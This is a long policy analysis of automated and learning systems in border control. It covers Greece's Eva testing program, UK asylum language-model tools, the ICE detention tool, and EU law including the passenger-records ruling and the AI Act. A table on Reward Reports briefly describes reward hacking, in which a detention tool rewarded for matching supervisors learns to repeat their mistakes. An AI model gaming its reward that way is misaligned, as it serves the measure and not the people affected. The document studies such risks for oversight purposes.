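The concern is reasonable, though the manuals can't show how staff behave. Asking for reasons is useful because they could help the department correct a bad rule. Entering an accepted recommendation in a second system also takes some work, so the difference in total effort may be smaller than it seems. The department could remove much of the imbalance by requiring a short reason for a random sample of acceptances.

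The regulator accepted the Home Office's description. It did not need to test the quality of review, because it was deciding whether the department could withhold information. The department checks its data and business rules once a year using a random sample. This can find a faulty rule, but someone would have to re-examine the cases to find careless approvals. Outsiders can't do this while parts of the rules remain secret.

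### The US dispute over "a principal basis"

In the United States, which safeguards apply can depend on whether there is a reviewer. A White House memo of April 2025 requires agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, such as assessing its effects, training staff and letting affected people appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these precautions. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

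The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has rated several tools as not high-impact even though the memo presumes they are. It reasons that it does not fully rely on their outputs when it makes decisions or acts. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that this is a loophole. Froude works at Democracy Forward, an American legal advocacy group, but wrote in a personal capacity.

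One of the disputed tools is a surveillance tower that uses a trained model to detect people near the border and alert agents. Nothing suggests that the model learns while in use. DHS says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go, and any arrest follows from that.

DHS is right that detecting a person isn't a judgement about that person. An agent who arrives can look, ask questions and leave. But DHS seems to replace the memo's test with an easier one. An output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one. If a tool counted as high-impact only when agencies relied on it fully, hardly any tool would qualify. Even ICE's detention tool wouldn't, because officers could always overrule it, although it strongly influenced whom they released.

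Froude also makes the broader claim that people cannot review an output independently because they can't unsee it. The court studies suggest that this goes too far, since judges and laboratory participants often departed from the advice they saw. The narrower point about the towers is stronger. Sending agents to a place is already an action, and the alert is the main reason for it, whatever the agents decide when they get there.

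### Signs that review is real

An authority can measure whether its officials are reviewing recommendations or merely approving them, most simply by recording how long they spend on each case. Open Rights Group reports that caseworkers using the Home Office's two language-model tools for asylum cases don't have to check the outputs against the original material, and that 9% of the interview summaries in a pilot were too flawed to use. Nearly a quarter of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the tools' outputs.

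Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) puts the time saved at 23 minutes a case. If checking a summary against the interview transcript took 15 minutes, the saving would fall to 8 minutes, so a manager who wants the full saving has a reason not to ask for the check. An authority should therefore count checking time before it claims a saving. It can also record how long a caseworker had the transcript open. If a caseworker approves a summary after opening a 40-page transcript for 20 seconds, that is good evidence that they didn't read it, although a longer time doesn't prove that they did.

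How often officers override a tool is harder to interpret. According to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, officers overrode nearly 22% of the ICE tool's decisions in its first year and 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014. The drop isn't evidence that the predictions improved, because ICE had changed the scoring to match its supervisors' decisions.

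Even a steady rejection rate can mislead, because it doesn't show whether officials are rejecting the right recommendations. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Two officials each reject 50, or 5%. The careful one catches 40 of the wrong recommendations, while the careless one, who rejects at random, catches two or three.

To test whether officials review recommendations carefully or rubber-stamp them, the authority could add some that it knows to be wrong, and make sure that nobody acts on any that officials miss. With 50 such cases, a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell the two apart. The authority could also have officials decide a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation. Comparing those decisions with the rest would show how much the tool influences officials.

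The third sign is that officials can stop the system. A caseworker may be free to reject each bad recommendation but unable to suspend the rule that keeps producing them. The authority needs a named person who can suspend it, and staff need to know how to reach that person.

To stop using a system, an authority also needs an earlier version or another method to fall back on. Eva's engineers kept an approved version of the software separate from the versions they were still testing, and they could return to an earlier version if an update failed. Greece could also have fallen back on random testing, its original plan. The Home Office told the ICO that staff consider the same factors whether they use IPIC or sort cases by hand, so a manual fallback seems possible there too. But staff who have relied on a tool for years may no longer have the time or skill to work without it. An authority can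 check this by switching the system off for a day each year.

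## What the law allows

A border authority may break the law by running a learning system, even if it can suspend that system. The closest EU precedent on systems that change their own rules is a 2022 case about airline booking records.

### The passenger-records ruling

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passenger name records, the details people give when they book a flight, to a unit in each member state. The unit's computers compare the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must review each match before the unit passes it on. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

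In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive but read it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

The judges also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the official reviewing the hit has nothing to check, and the passenger can't effectively challenge the result in court, for example by arguing that it was discriminatory. The right to an effective remedy comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the argument about court challenges could apply well beyond booking records.

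Human review was very important because most hits were wrong. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected the computers' hits for at least five in six of the people identified. The judges concluded that the scheme's suitability "essentially depends" on the review working properly. Biltgen (2024), a judge at the Court, warned in the speech *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* that opaque systems require "an increasing degree of blind trust" from their users and the people they affect.

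The ruling clearly excludes systems that learn while in use with nobody reviewing the changes, and clearly permits fixed criteria written by people. Lawyers disagree about models that staff retrain periodically. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, reads the ruling as effectively banning machine learning. A 2023 post on Verfassungsblog, an online journal of constitutional law, describes the relevant passage as ambiguous and suggests that it may allow machine learning under very strict conditions.

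The second reading fits the wording better, since a model that staff retrain, examine and approve does not change without human review. But the judges' concern about opacity applies as much to a frozen model as to one that changes daily. A retrained model would probably be acceptable if it used a short list of weighted factors, but probably not if staff could not explain its results.

The ruling would not have bound Greece's use of Eva directly, because Eva used arrival forms and looked for infections. A court applying the same reasoning would have less reason to object to Eva's opacity, since anyone with the data could recalculate its estimates. It would have more reason to object to how changes were reviewed, because nobody approved each one before the program used it to choose travellers. The judges did not decide whether daily checks like those of Greece's epidemiologists count as review.

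The ruling also seems to prevent officials from using the directive's criteria for exploration. The judges held that the criteria must target people "who might be reasonably suspected" of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. Officials who check a passenger because they know little about that passenger's route have no such suspicion.

The judges required regular reviews that use experience to reduce false positives. Staff can drop a criterion that produces only false hits, but the reviews won't reveal offenders who match none of the criteria, because of selective labels: the authority learns outcomes only for the people it investigates. Accepting this gap is defensible when the alternative is investigating people without suspicion, but it limits what an authority can learn about its own accuracy.

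### Border uses under the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers many more border systems than the passenger-records directive. Its list of high-risk uses includes four in migration, asylum and border control:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessing a risk posed by someone who intends to enter or has entered a member state, including a security risk, a risk of irregular migration or a health risk
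- helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when checking travel documents

A high-risk label allows the use but brings duties on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

Some systems fall outside the Act. *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. It says only that they "may" adapt after launch, so a fixed model can qualify. But the Act's introduction excludes software that just carries out rules written entirely by people. A European version of the UK's streaming tool might therefore have fallen outside the Act, even though it used a list of suspect nationalities and had a feedback loop. That seems to be a gap, although data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

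A provider, usually the developer, can also argue that a system on the list isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider of a tool that summarises asylum interviews might make this argument. It can't do so if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, behaviour or movements.

Refugee placement is harder to classify. GeoMatch predicts employment after officials have granted protection, so it neither assesses a risk nor helps officials examine an asylum claim. The Act separately lists systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, but choosing a region is not obviously the same as deciding eligibility. Dutch officials could plausibly argue that their version isn't high-risk, even though it can affect where a family lives for years.

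The Act bans some uses outright, including using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. This ban could cover a tool that rated individual travellers as likely smugglers from their nationality and age alone. According to the Act's introduction, it does not cover customs tools that predict where illegal goods are, for example from known trafficking routes.

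#### Feedback loops and oversight

For high-risk systems that keep learning after launch, providers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable mitigation measures. The rule must still allow a system to learn from its own results, because a contextual bandit learns in no other way. Exploration is an obvious mitigation, and a provider could help show that it complied by reporting how many tests each group received.

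The feedback-loop rule does not mention retrained systems, but providers who train a model on data must examine that data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs. A customs service that retrained its model only on its own targeted inspections would also have to address this problem.

Under the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every output, so Greece could probably have kept Eva's automatic test lists if trained staff could have intervened.

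The EU AI Act gives migration authorities two notable exceptions. The Act normally requires two people to verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for border control, migration, asylum and policing if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Migration systems are also listed in a section of the EU's register of high-risk AI that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see.

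### Dates after the 2026 omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Most of the bans on certain AI uses have applied since February 2025.

| Type of system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Border system launched on or after 2 December 2027 | From launch |
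| Border system that a public authority used before then | After a significant design change, or by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI component of a large EU migration database, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

ETIAS is one of the databases in the last row. The omnibus moved the general start date but not that row's dates, so, oddly, an AI component added to ETIAS later may have to comply sooner. A component added in July 2027 would have until the end of 2030. One added in October 2027 would apparently fall under the general rule for public authorities, with a deadline five months earlier. One added in January 2028 would have to comply immediately.

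The grace period for existing systems is also hard to apply to a system that learns while in use. Any significant change to a system's design ends the grace period, but lawmakers did not specify whether daily learning counts as such a change. The better view is probably that the design is the learning procedure, which stays the same while the estimates change. An authority that launches such a system in early 2027 would be wise to record that procedure in detail, because otherwise it could not later show that the design had not changed.

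### Classifying Eva under the Act

If Greece rebuilt Eva and launched it in 2028, the program would probably count as an AI system, because the original derived traveller types, risk estimates and test lists from data. Its use also seems to be on the high-risk list, since Eva helped assess the health risk posed by people entering the country.

Greece could object that Eva never assessed any individual, because it estimated prevalence for groups and then picked travellers at random within them. This objection would probably fail, because the group estimate determined each household's chance of a test. Eva also used personal data to evaluate likely infection, which looks like profiling even though codes replaced the names. If it was profiling, Greece could not argue that Eva performed only a preparatory task.

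Greece would have a better case that the country estimates used for grey-listing were not high-risk, because the estimates were about countries and officials made the grey-listing decisions. If that argument succeeded, the Act would regulate testing more strictly than grey-listing, even though grey-listing had the larger effect on travel.

As the public body using it, Greece would also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. The omnibus lets authorities reuse parts of their data protection assessment to do this. Even a quick assessment might take too long in a pandemic, but the Act lets a national regulator temporarily authorise a system to protect life and health while the provider completes its technical assessment. Eva could therefore probably have started on time.

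A system needs a new technical assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that result from the system's learning are exempt if the provider documented them in advance, and this exemption would probably cover Eva's routine updates.

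| Change to Eva | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly update of risk estimates | No, if documented | The same formula processes new results |
| Weekly decision on which regions become traveller types | No, if documented | The procedure for choosing regions stays the same |
| Designers adjust how heavily the program discounts its evidence | No, within a documented range | Staff set the limits in advance |
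| Adding occupation to the risk model | Probably | A new input could affect accuracy and bias |
| Replacing the estimates with a gradient-boosted model | Probably | Officials could find the results much harder to interpret |
| Using the program to predict who will overstay | Yes | The purpose is different |

The first three answers depend on how precise the documents are. If a provider only had to write that "the system will learn from new data", it could avoid reassessment however the system changed. The exemption covers changes in performance as well as in the system, so the documents should also include a performance forecast. For example, the provider might state that targeted tests will find at least 1.3 times as many infections per test as random ones. If the ratio fell to 1.1 in October, the change would fall outside the provider's plan, and the case for a new assessment would be strong.

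The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after launch. Its introduction (reproduced by AI Act Explorer) describes this monitoring as key to handling risks from systems that continue to learn. The omnibus replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish as part of guidance by 2 September 2027.

### ETIAS and visa screening rules

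The ETIAS law puts people in charge of changing the rules. According to the European Parliament, officials use statistics and reports to identify characteristics of groups of travellers associated with a risk. They interpret these to define specific risks, which form the basis for the indicators. The ETIAS Central Unit must consult a board of national and EU officials before setting or changing the indicators. According to the European Commission, the unit is part of Frontex, the EU's border agency.

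The law forbids indicators based solely on sex or age, and any indicators based on information revealing race, ethnic origin, religion or several other characteristics. It permits the use of nationality and place of residence, so an indicator that combined one nationality with one city could select mostly members of one ethnic group without naming an ethnicity.

The system automatically approves any application that produces no hits. If an application matches an indicator, officials in the responsible country must assess it individually and cannot refuse it just because of the match. This protects applicants from automatic refusal, but officials never examine the risky applications that the indicators miss.

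The ETIAS rules probably change too slowly for a fast epidemic. *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist* covers "high epidemic risks", which officials define partly using data published by health agencies. Similar public data predicted travellers' risk only weakly in Greece. Officials could revise an indicator before the required six-monthly review, but test results from Eva, the Greek system, were out of date after about two weeks.

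Machine learning in ETIAS would be easiest to defend if it only suggested indicators for staff to check. If software rewrote the indicators itself, it would take over a job that the law gives to the Central Unit, and lawyers could cite the passenger-records ruling against it.

Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, attributes the ETIAS delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, a database that records when non-EU visitors enter and leave. These records also matter for accuracy because they can show who overstayed. Without them, officials defining the risks would have to rely more on refusals, which are other officials' decisions.

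In 2021, EU lawmakers approved a similar scheme for visa applicants, providing for risk indicators in the Visa Information System, the EU's database of visa applications. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2022) objected that the Commission's original proposal had contained no such profiling. Lawmakers added it during negotiations, so the supervisor could not assess it before they adopted the law. This was a poor way to introduce profiling of people who cannot travel without a visa.

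### Automated decisions and data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An authority can make such decisions if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A court could reasonably find that Eva's automatic selections had a significant effect on travellers, so a government would be safer relying on a specific law than on its general public health powers.

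Having an official make the final decision does not always avoid this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a European detention tool whose recommendations officers almost always followed could count as making automated decisions, even if an officer signed each order. Evidence of how officials use a score can therefore help determine whether the rule applies.

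When police or border authorities process data to prevent or investigate crime, an EU directive usually applies instead of the GDPR. The directive has a similar rule on automated decisions and bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

The omnibus allows providers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. They also cannot pass it to other parties, which could make an independent audit difficult. An outside auditor might have to send test programs to the authority and receive only totals back.

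### Discrimination law

The passenger-records ruling also bars indirect discrimination, in which neutral criteria put people of a particular race, ethnic origin, religion or other protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The judges suggested looking at how people prepare for and make a journey, and required the criteria to take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt.

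Nationality is not on that list. The EU's main directive against racial discrimination does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality either, or rules on the entry of non-EU citizens. States can therefore require visas from citizens of some countries and not others. But an authority that uses nationality as a substitute for ethnicity takes a legal risk, and human rights law can still require good reasons for treating nationalities differently.

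Treating travellers differently because of their ethnicity can be unlawful even when ethnicity helps predict what they will do. In 2004, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on checks by British immigration officers at Prague airport. The officers had questioned Roma travellers more sceptically because Roma were more likely to claim asylum in Britain. The judges held that this was direct racial discrimination despite the statistical reason for it. A learning system that learned the same pattern and used ethnicity to select travellers would be open to the same objection.

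Eva's use of travel origin is much easier to defend. Travel origin is not the same as ethnicity, so any claim would probably be for indirect discrimination. An authority can usually justify indirect discrimination if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Greece could point to recent laboratory results and a short isolation period, but its argument would weaken if it kept testing one group heavily after infections in that group had fallen.

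Unequal treatment is harder to control in a learning system, because a rule that is lawful in August can place a heavy burden on one ethnic group by October without anyone editing it. Suppose a system tests 15% of one minority and 12% of everyone else when officials approve it, but 60% and 8% two months later. The authority would therefore need to monitor test rates during operation and decide in advance how large a gap requires an explanation.

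### The UK, the US and Canada

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rule on automated decisions that Britain had inherited from the GDPR. An authority may now generally make significant decisions automatically if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain where a decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement, so the rules would still apply if an official merely clicked "accept".

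UK equality law treats nationality as part of race, but ministers can authorise immigration officials to discriminate by nationality in some circumstances. Public bodies still have a duty to consider the risk of unlawful discrimination. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached that duty by not doing enough to check whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. A border agency that buys a learning system therefore can't rely on the supplier's assurances alone.

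In the United States, the main federal rules on government AI are in White House memorandum M-25-21. It requires agencies to test high-impact AI before launch and to keep monitoring it for changes in the system, its data or its setting. Agencies had a year to put these and other precautions in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply unless they have a waiver. The monitoring duty covers learning systems, but the memo has no equivalent of the EU exemption for changes that a provider documents in advance. Because the memo is an executive branch instruction, a later administration can replace it without asking Congress.

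Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make federal administrative decisions or help officials make them, so it can include simple rule-based tools that might fall outside the EU's AI Act. Departments must complete a questionnaire that gives each system an impact level from I to IV, publish the results, and review them when the system's functions or scope change. At levels III and IV, where effects are hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

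Under the Canadian approach, a system like Eva would probably be at level I or II, because a day or two of isolation is brief, so it could choose travellers without an official approving each one. A tool that recommended detention would probably rank higher, because someone held for weeks can lose a job or a home, and an official would have to make the decision. For border work, rating systems by their effects makes more sense than rating them by whether they use machine learning, although it depends on departments rating their own systems honestly.

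## Disclosure, appeal and audit after launch

Suppose a system like Eva picks a traveller for a test on Monday, and on Friday the traveller asks why. By then the program has run several more times, each time dropping the oldest day of results and adding a newer one, so the estimate behind Monday's test is gone unless someone saved it.

The estimate can change a lot in four days. Suppose that on Monday the program had 3 positives in 600 tests for the traveller's country. With an overall rate of 2 in 1,000 and a prior strength of 300, it estimated a rate of 4 in 1,000. By Friday, two of those positives have dropped out of the 14-day window, leaving 1 positive in 600 tests and an estimate of 1.8 in 1,000. An official who reran the program on Friday would find that the country's estimated risk was slightly below average, and would have no good answer for the traveller.

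### What to keep for each decision

An official can rerun a case on a fixed system as it is, but if the system has been retrained, the official needs the version that was in use on the day of the decision. If the system learns while in use, the official also needs the data exactly as they stood at the time, because a laboratory may since have corrected a result or sent in a late one.

| Record | Example for a system like Eva |
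|---|---|
| Version and settings | The code in use, and how heavily it discounted its evidence that night |
| Inputs | The household's answers, the port and the tests available there |
| Estimate | The traveller type's estimated prevalence, its uncertainty and its index at midnight |
| Chance of selection | 40 tests for 160 travellers of that type at the port, or 25% |
| Action and result | Tested; negative after 30 hours |
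| Override and reason | A border agent added a traveller who was coughing |

The chance of selection is easy to overlook because the program doesn't use it after making the list. Without it, nobody can tell the traveller whether the test was nearly certain or a matter of luck, and inverse propensity weighting is impossible or depends on guesswork. If the chance is known, Monday's traveller can be told that recent tests had found more infections than usual among people from that country, so the program gave 40 tests to the 160 travellers due at the port, and a random draw picked this traveller for one of them.

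Storage is a minor obstacle. Eva covered about 170 countries and 40 points of entry, so one night's estimates and allocations would fit in a table of about 7,000 rows containing no names.

When a language model summarises interviews, the record also needs to include the summary itself. The model can write a different summary of the same transcript on a second run, so saving the model version and the transcript may not be enough to recover what the caseworker read.

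*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) sets out 17 questions for teams that build learning drones and vehicles, including whether the team keeps enough information to analyse a failure afterwards. Teams have to back each answer with evidence or a justification, because safety documents that start from a claim can encourage people to look only for evidence that supports it. Border auditors could require the same, although the framework has been tried on only three engineering projects, none at a border.

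### Reward Reports

Decision records show why a system picked someone, but not why its designers chose that objective or left out certain data. Gilbert and colleagues propose documenting these choices separately in a Reward Report, which the designers write before launch and revise while the system runs. It covers what the system maximises, whom it affects, how the designers tested it, and which alternatives they rejected.

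The white paper examines four design choices and links each to a risk. Its examples come mostly from cars, social media and power grids, so the border examples in this table are new.

| Design choice | Risk | Possible form at a border |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | Inappropriate flow: information reaches people who should not have it | To plan over a traveller's whole stay, a health program starts collecting hotel and police records |
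| What counts as reward | Reward hacking: the system scores well in a way nobody wanted | A detention tool rewarded for matching supervisors' decisions learns to repeat their mistakes |
| Which inputs and actions to leave out | Regulatory capture: authorities reorganise their work around what the system can use | Health officials stop collecting travel histories because the program uses only country of origin |
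| Whether several learning systems interact | Goodhart's law: a measure stops being useful once others react to it | Two countries' patrol programs each push smugglers towards the other and both report success |

The planning horizon is the least obvious of these. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which may brake hard at every stop sign if it plans only a moment ahead, but may crawl along to save fuel or prepare for a congested junction miles away if it plans too far ahead. Eva's designers chose a planning horizon of a whole season.

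Reward Reports fit border work imperfectly because leaving out information at a border is often a legal duty and a protection for travellers, whereas Gilbert and colleagues treat it mainly as a danger. A Reward Report for a border system should therefore justify the data it includes as well as the data it omits.

Designers must also set a schedule for revising the report, list the events that trigger an earlier revision, and keep a changelog that records when they changed the system and why. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) describes the changelog as the central difference between reward reports and other machine learning documentation. Eva's nightly updates would have crowded out other entries in such a log, so they belong in the decision records. The changelog would cover changes that people made, such as a new discount setting.

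*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that the format also suits systems not built as reinforcement learning, if they use data from their surroundings to serve a designer's goal. That would make it useful for retrained tools and for systems like the UK's visa streaming tool, whose feedback loop included the staff who revised it.

The main weakness of these reports is that designers write them about their own work. Gilbert and colleagues want outside bodies to use the reports for continuous oversight, but a regulator who receives nothing else would learn only what the designers thought worth including.

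### A short report for Eva

Eva's designers published far more than most authorities do, so an outsider can fill in much of a Reward Report for Eva. The table below uses the white paper's six headings, and its last column lists items that do not seem to be public.

| Heading | Published | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Academic designers working with the Greek government; 40 points of entry; 6 August to the end of October 2020 | Whom a traveller could contact about being selected |
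| Optimisation intent | Catch as many infected travellers as possible over the season, within each port's supply of tests; main danger is outdated estimates | Any level of performance at which officials would have stopped it |
| Institutional interface | COVID-19 taskforce met the designers twice a week; travellers could ask for deletion of their data | Whether anyone could contest a selection, and whether anyone tried |
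| Implementation | Risk estimates by country or region; 14 days of results; public code | The discount setting in force on each night |
| Evaluation | About 1.85 times as many infections as random testing in peak season, by the designers' estimate | An independent check; the exact number of infections |
| System maintenance | Nightly estimates, weekly traveller types, an approved version to fall back on | A dated changelog; a date for deleting the records |

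The published facts mostly cover how the program worked and how well, leaving gaps mainly about what would happen if a traveller objected or the program failed. Officials may have settled some of these points privately, and the pressure of a pandemic is a fair excuse for not writing them up. A changelog would still have been useful, because without one an auditor could have mistaken the mid-August jump in exploration, which followed a round of grey-listing, for a fault.

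A similar table for most of the UK's immigration tools would be largely empty in the middle column.

### The UK: secrecy and the October 2026 report

Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* draws on published research, expert interviews and Home Office documents released under freedom-of-information law. The report describes officials routinely citing national security to refuse requests or redact what they release. In at least one case, according to Chiusi, the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings.

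Cerberus is a Home Office project that assesses risks at the border. The public cannot find out whether it uses written rules or machine learning, according to a passage from Chiusi's report quoted in Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge it properly, because they don't know whether to look for a biased rule, biased training data or a feedback loop.

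Open Rights Group's *New report*, the press notice that accompanied Chiusi's work, calls this "near total secrecy". That seems right for Cerberus, although the Home Office has published an assessment of whether the project is a proper use of public money. It is an overstatement for other tools, since campaigners have obtained manuals for IPIC and pilot results for the asylum summaries. Open Rights Group also campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it is not neutral. But outsiders learned most of what they know about these tools through requests and complaints, and the department would have made that easier if it wanted scrutiny.

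Open Rights Group has learned most about the two language-model tools used in asylum casework. These are a different kind of system from Eva and are not known to learn from each case. The group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026, reports that the Home Office uses the tools in every asylum decision and does not tell applicants. Specialists checked 0.3% of the interview summaries produced between April and July. Error rates in spot checks were higher than in the pilot.

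The number of checks matters more than the percentage of summaries checked. If the tool had produced 20,000 summaries in those months, checking 0.3% would mean checking 60. If 9% of all summaries were seriously flawed, the share that the pilot found too flawed to use, a random check of 60 could easily give a figure anywhere from 2% to 16%. That range is too wide to show whether a new version had made things worse. A few hundred checks a month would be enough, and would take specialists much less time than the tool is supposed to save.

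The Home Office does not appear to have replied publicly to the October report. In March 2026 it did reply to a legal opinion by three barristers, who concluded that failing to inform applicants about the tools was probably unlawful. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* summarises the opinion. Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, a repost of a news story, quotes a department spokesperson as saying, "AI will not decide asylum claims." The spokesperson added that trained officials would make the decisions and that AI would help them work faster and better.

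The barristers' point about disclosure holds even if an official makes every decision, because a summary that leaves out a key event can mislead the official. Britain already has a public register for government algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In June, Open Rights Group called on ministers to enter both tools in it and to publish the full assessments of the tools' effects on privacy and equality. A register entry would disclose nothing about any asylum claim, so it is hard to see what keeping the tools off the register protects.

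### Greece: the refugee-camp decision

In Greece, a regulator with legal powers has investigated two systems, Centaur and Hyperion, in refugee camps on the Aegean islands. Unlike Eva, both are surveillance systems. Centaur sends camera and drone footage to a control room in Athens and uses software to flag suspicious movement. Hyperion controls the gates with fingerprints and identity cards. Neither is publicly known to learn from its own results.

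The Greek data protection authority ruled on them in April 2024 (Decision 13/2024), after a complaint from three organisations and the academic Niovi Vavoula. It fined the migration ministry €175,000, the largest penalty it had imposed on a public body. Of this, €100,000 was for incomplete assessments of the effects on people's data. The other €75,000 was for withholding so much essential information that the authority could not tell whether the data processing was legal.

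According to a follow-up report hosted by Homo Digitalis, a digital rights group and one of the complainants, the ministry first justified the processing by its "legitimate interests", a ground that public authorities cannot use for their official tasks. It then relied on consent, citing a document that people signed at registration, but the authority rejected this too. The ministry had given no information about Centaur's automated functions, lacked written contracts with everyone who handled the data, and had kept no record of the processing before it started. The authority could not rule out that the systems processed sensitive data such as ethnic origin.

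The authority gave the ministry until July 2024 to comply. The follow-up report, based on 27 interviews and a legal analysis, concludes that the ministry did not comply at the camp on Samos. Campaigners wrote the report, so a formal finding by the authority would carry more weight.

Residents could hardly have complained earlier about systems they didn't know existed. Computer Weekly's *Greek authorities subject refugees to invasive surveillance* describes a separate study in which campaigners interviewed 59 residents of the Samos camp, 92% of whom said the authorities had not told them about the cameras. The interviewees were not a random sample, but all seven camp workers the researchers interviewed said the same. The ministry did not respond to the magazine's questions.

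The researchers also helped residents use their legal right to request their own data. Some received video footage with the logo of an Israeli software company, which revealed who had supplied the analysis. Such requests could help people whom a program has scored, if they suspect that it scored them and the authority kept the score.

### Why appeals are hard

An appeal has to identify a mistake, which can be difficult. Karaiskou and Vavoula (the academic who joined the Greek complaint) conclude in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the remedies in ETIAS and the EU's Visa Information System look complete on paper but fall short in practice. Applicants are usually outside the EU, may not know the language or the legal system, and struggle to find or afford a specialist lawyer. Several national and EU bodies may supply data for one decision, which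 often makes it untraceable and poorly justified.

Data matching and profiling call for different explanations. Data matching compares an application with existing records. If it confuses the applicant with someone on a watchlist who has the same name, for example, the applicant can prove the mistake with a birth certificate. Profiling compares the applicant with a pattern. Every fact in the file may be correct, so the applicant can only dispute the claim that people of that age, nationality and occupation tend to overstay. To do that, they need to know which pattern they matched and how often it is right.

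Under the ETIAS law, refused applicants are told the ground for refusal and can appeal in the country that refused them. But a ground such as "illegal immigration risk" does not identify the indicator that led an official to review the application. Because the official must assess each application individually, the written reasons may never mention the indicator, even if it influenced how the official read the file.

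The UK asylum tools are a simpler case to remedy. The Home Office could give applicants the summary of their interview and a week to correct it before deciding their claim. Applicants know better than anyone whether the summary leaves out something important. Pete Wishart, an MP who wrote a foreword to Chiusi's report, argues that applicants need to know about the technology and have "the chance to challenge its output".

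Appeals are more useful against harms that last long enough for an appeal to end them, such as detention or a refused visa. A traveller whom Eva selected would have finished isolating before a tribunal could begin reviewing the case, so the useful safeguards were an audit of the whole system and a phone number for urgent problems.

Individual appeals are also a poor way to discover a pattern. According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, New Zealand withdrew a risk tool used in deportation cases after evidence emerged that it was targeting Indian students, which no student could have shown from their own file alone.

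A successful appeal should correct the system's training data as well as the person's case. Suppose a visa office refuses 200 applicants of one nationality and judges overturn 40 of the refusals. If the office retrains its model on all 200, the model will keep learning from decisions that a court found wrong. The office therefore needs records that link each refusal to its entry in the training data.

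### Secrecy and confidential inspection

Governments have some good reasons for secrecy. If smugglers learn that a one-way ticket bought with cash leads to a search, they will buy return tickets by card. Details of a security system may reveal what the authorities know about a threat, and suppliers want to protect their software from competitors. Publishing results for very small groups can also expose individual travellers.

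The argument that disclosure helps people evade checks is strongest for fixed rules, because a leaked rule stays useful until somebody changes it. It is weaker for systems that learn while in use. Eva's estimates for 10 August would have told a traveller little about the list for 10 September, and most infected travellers without symptoms did not know they had a reason to avoid testing. An authority could publish such estimates a month late with little risk of evasion. Random checks need even less secrecy, since nobody can learn to avoid them.

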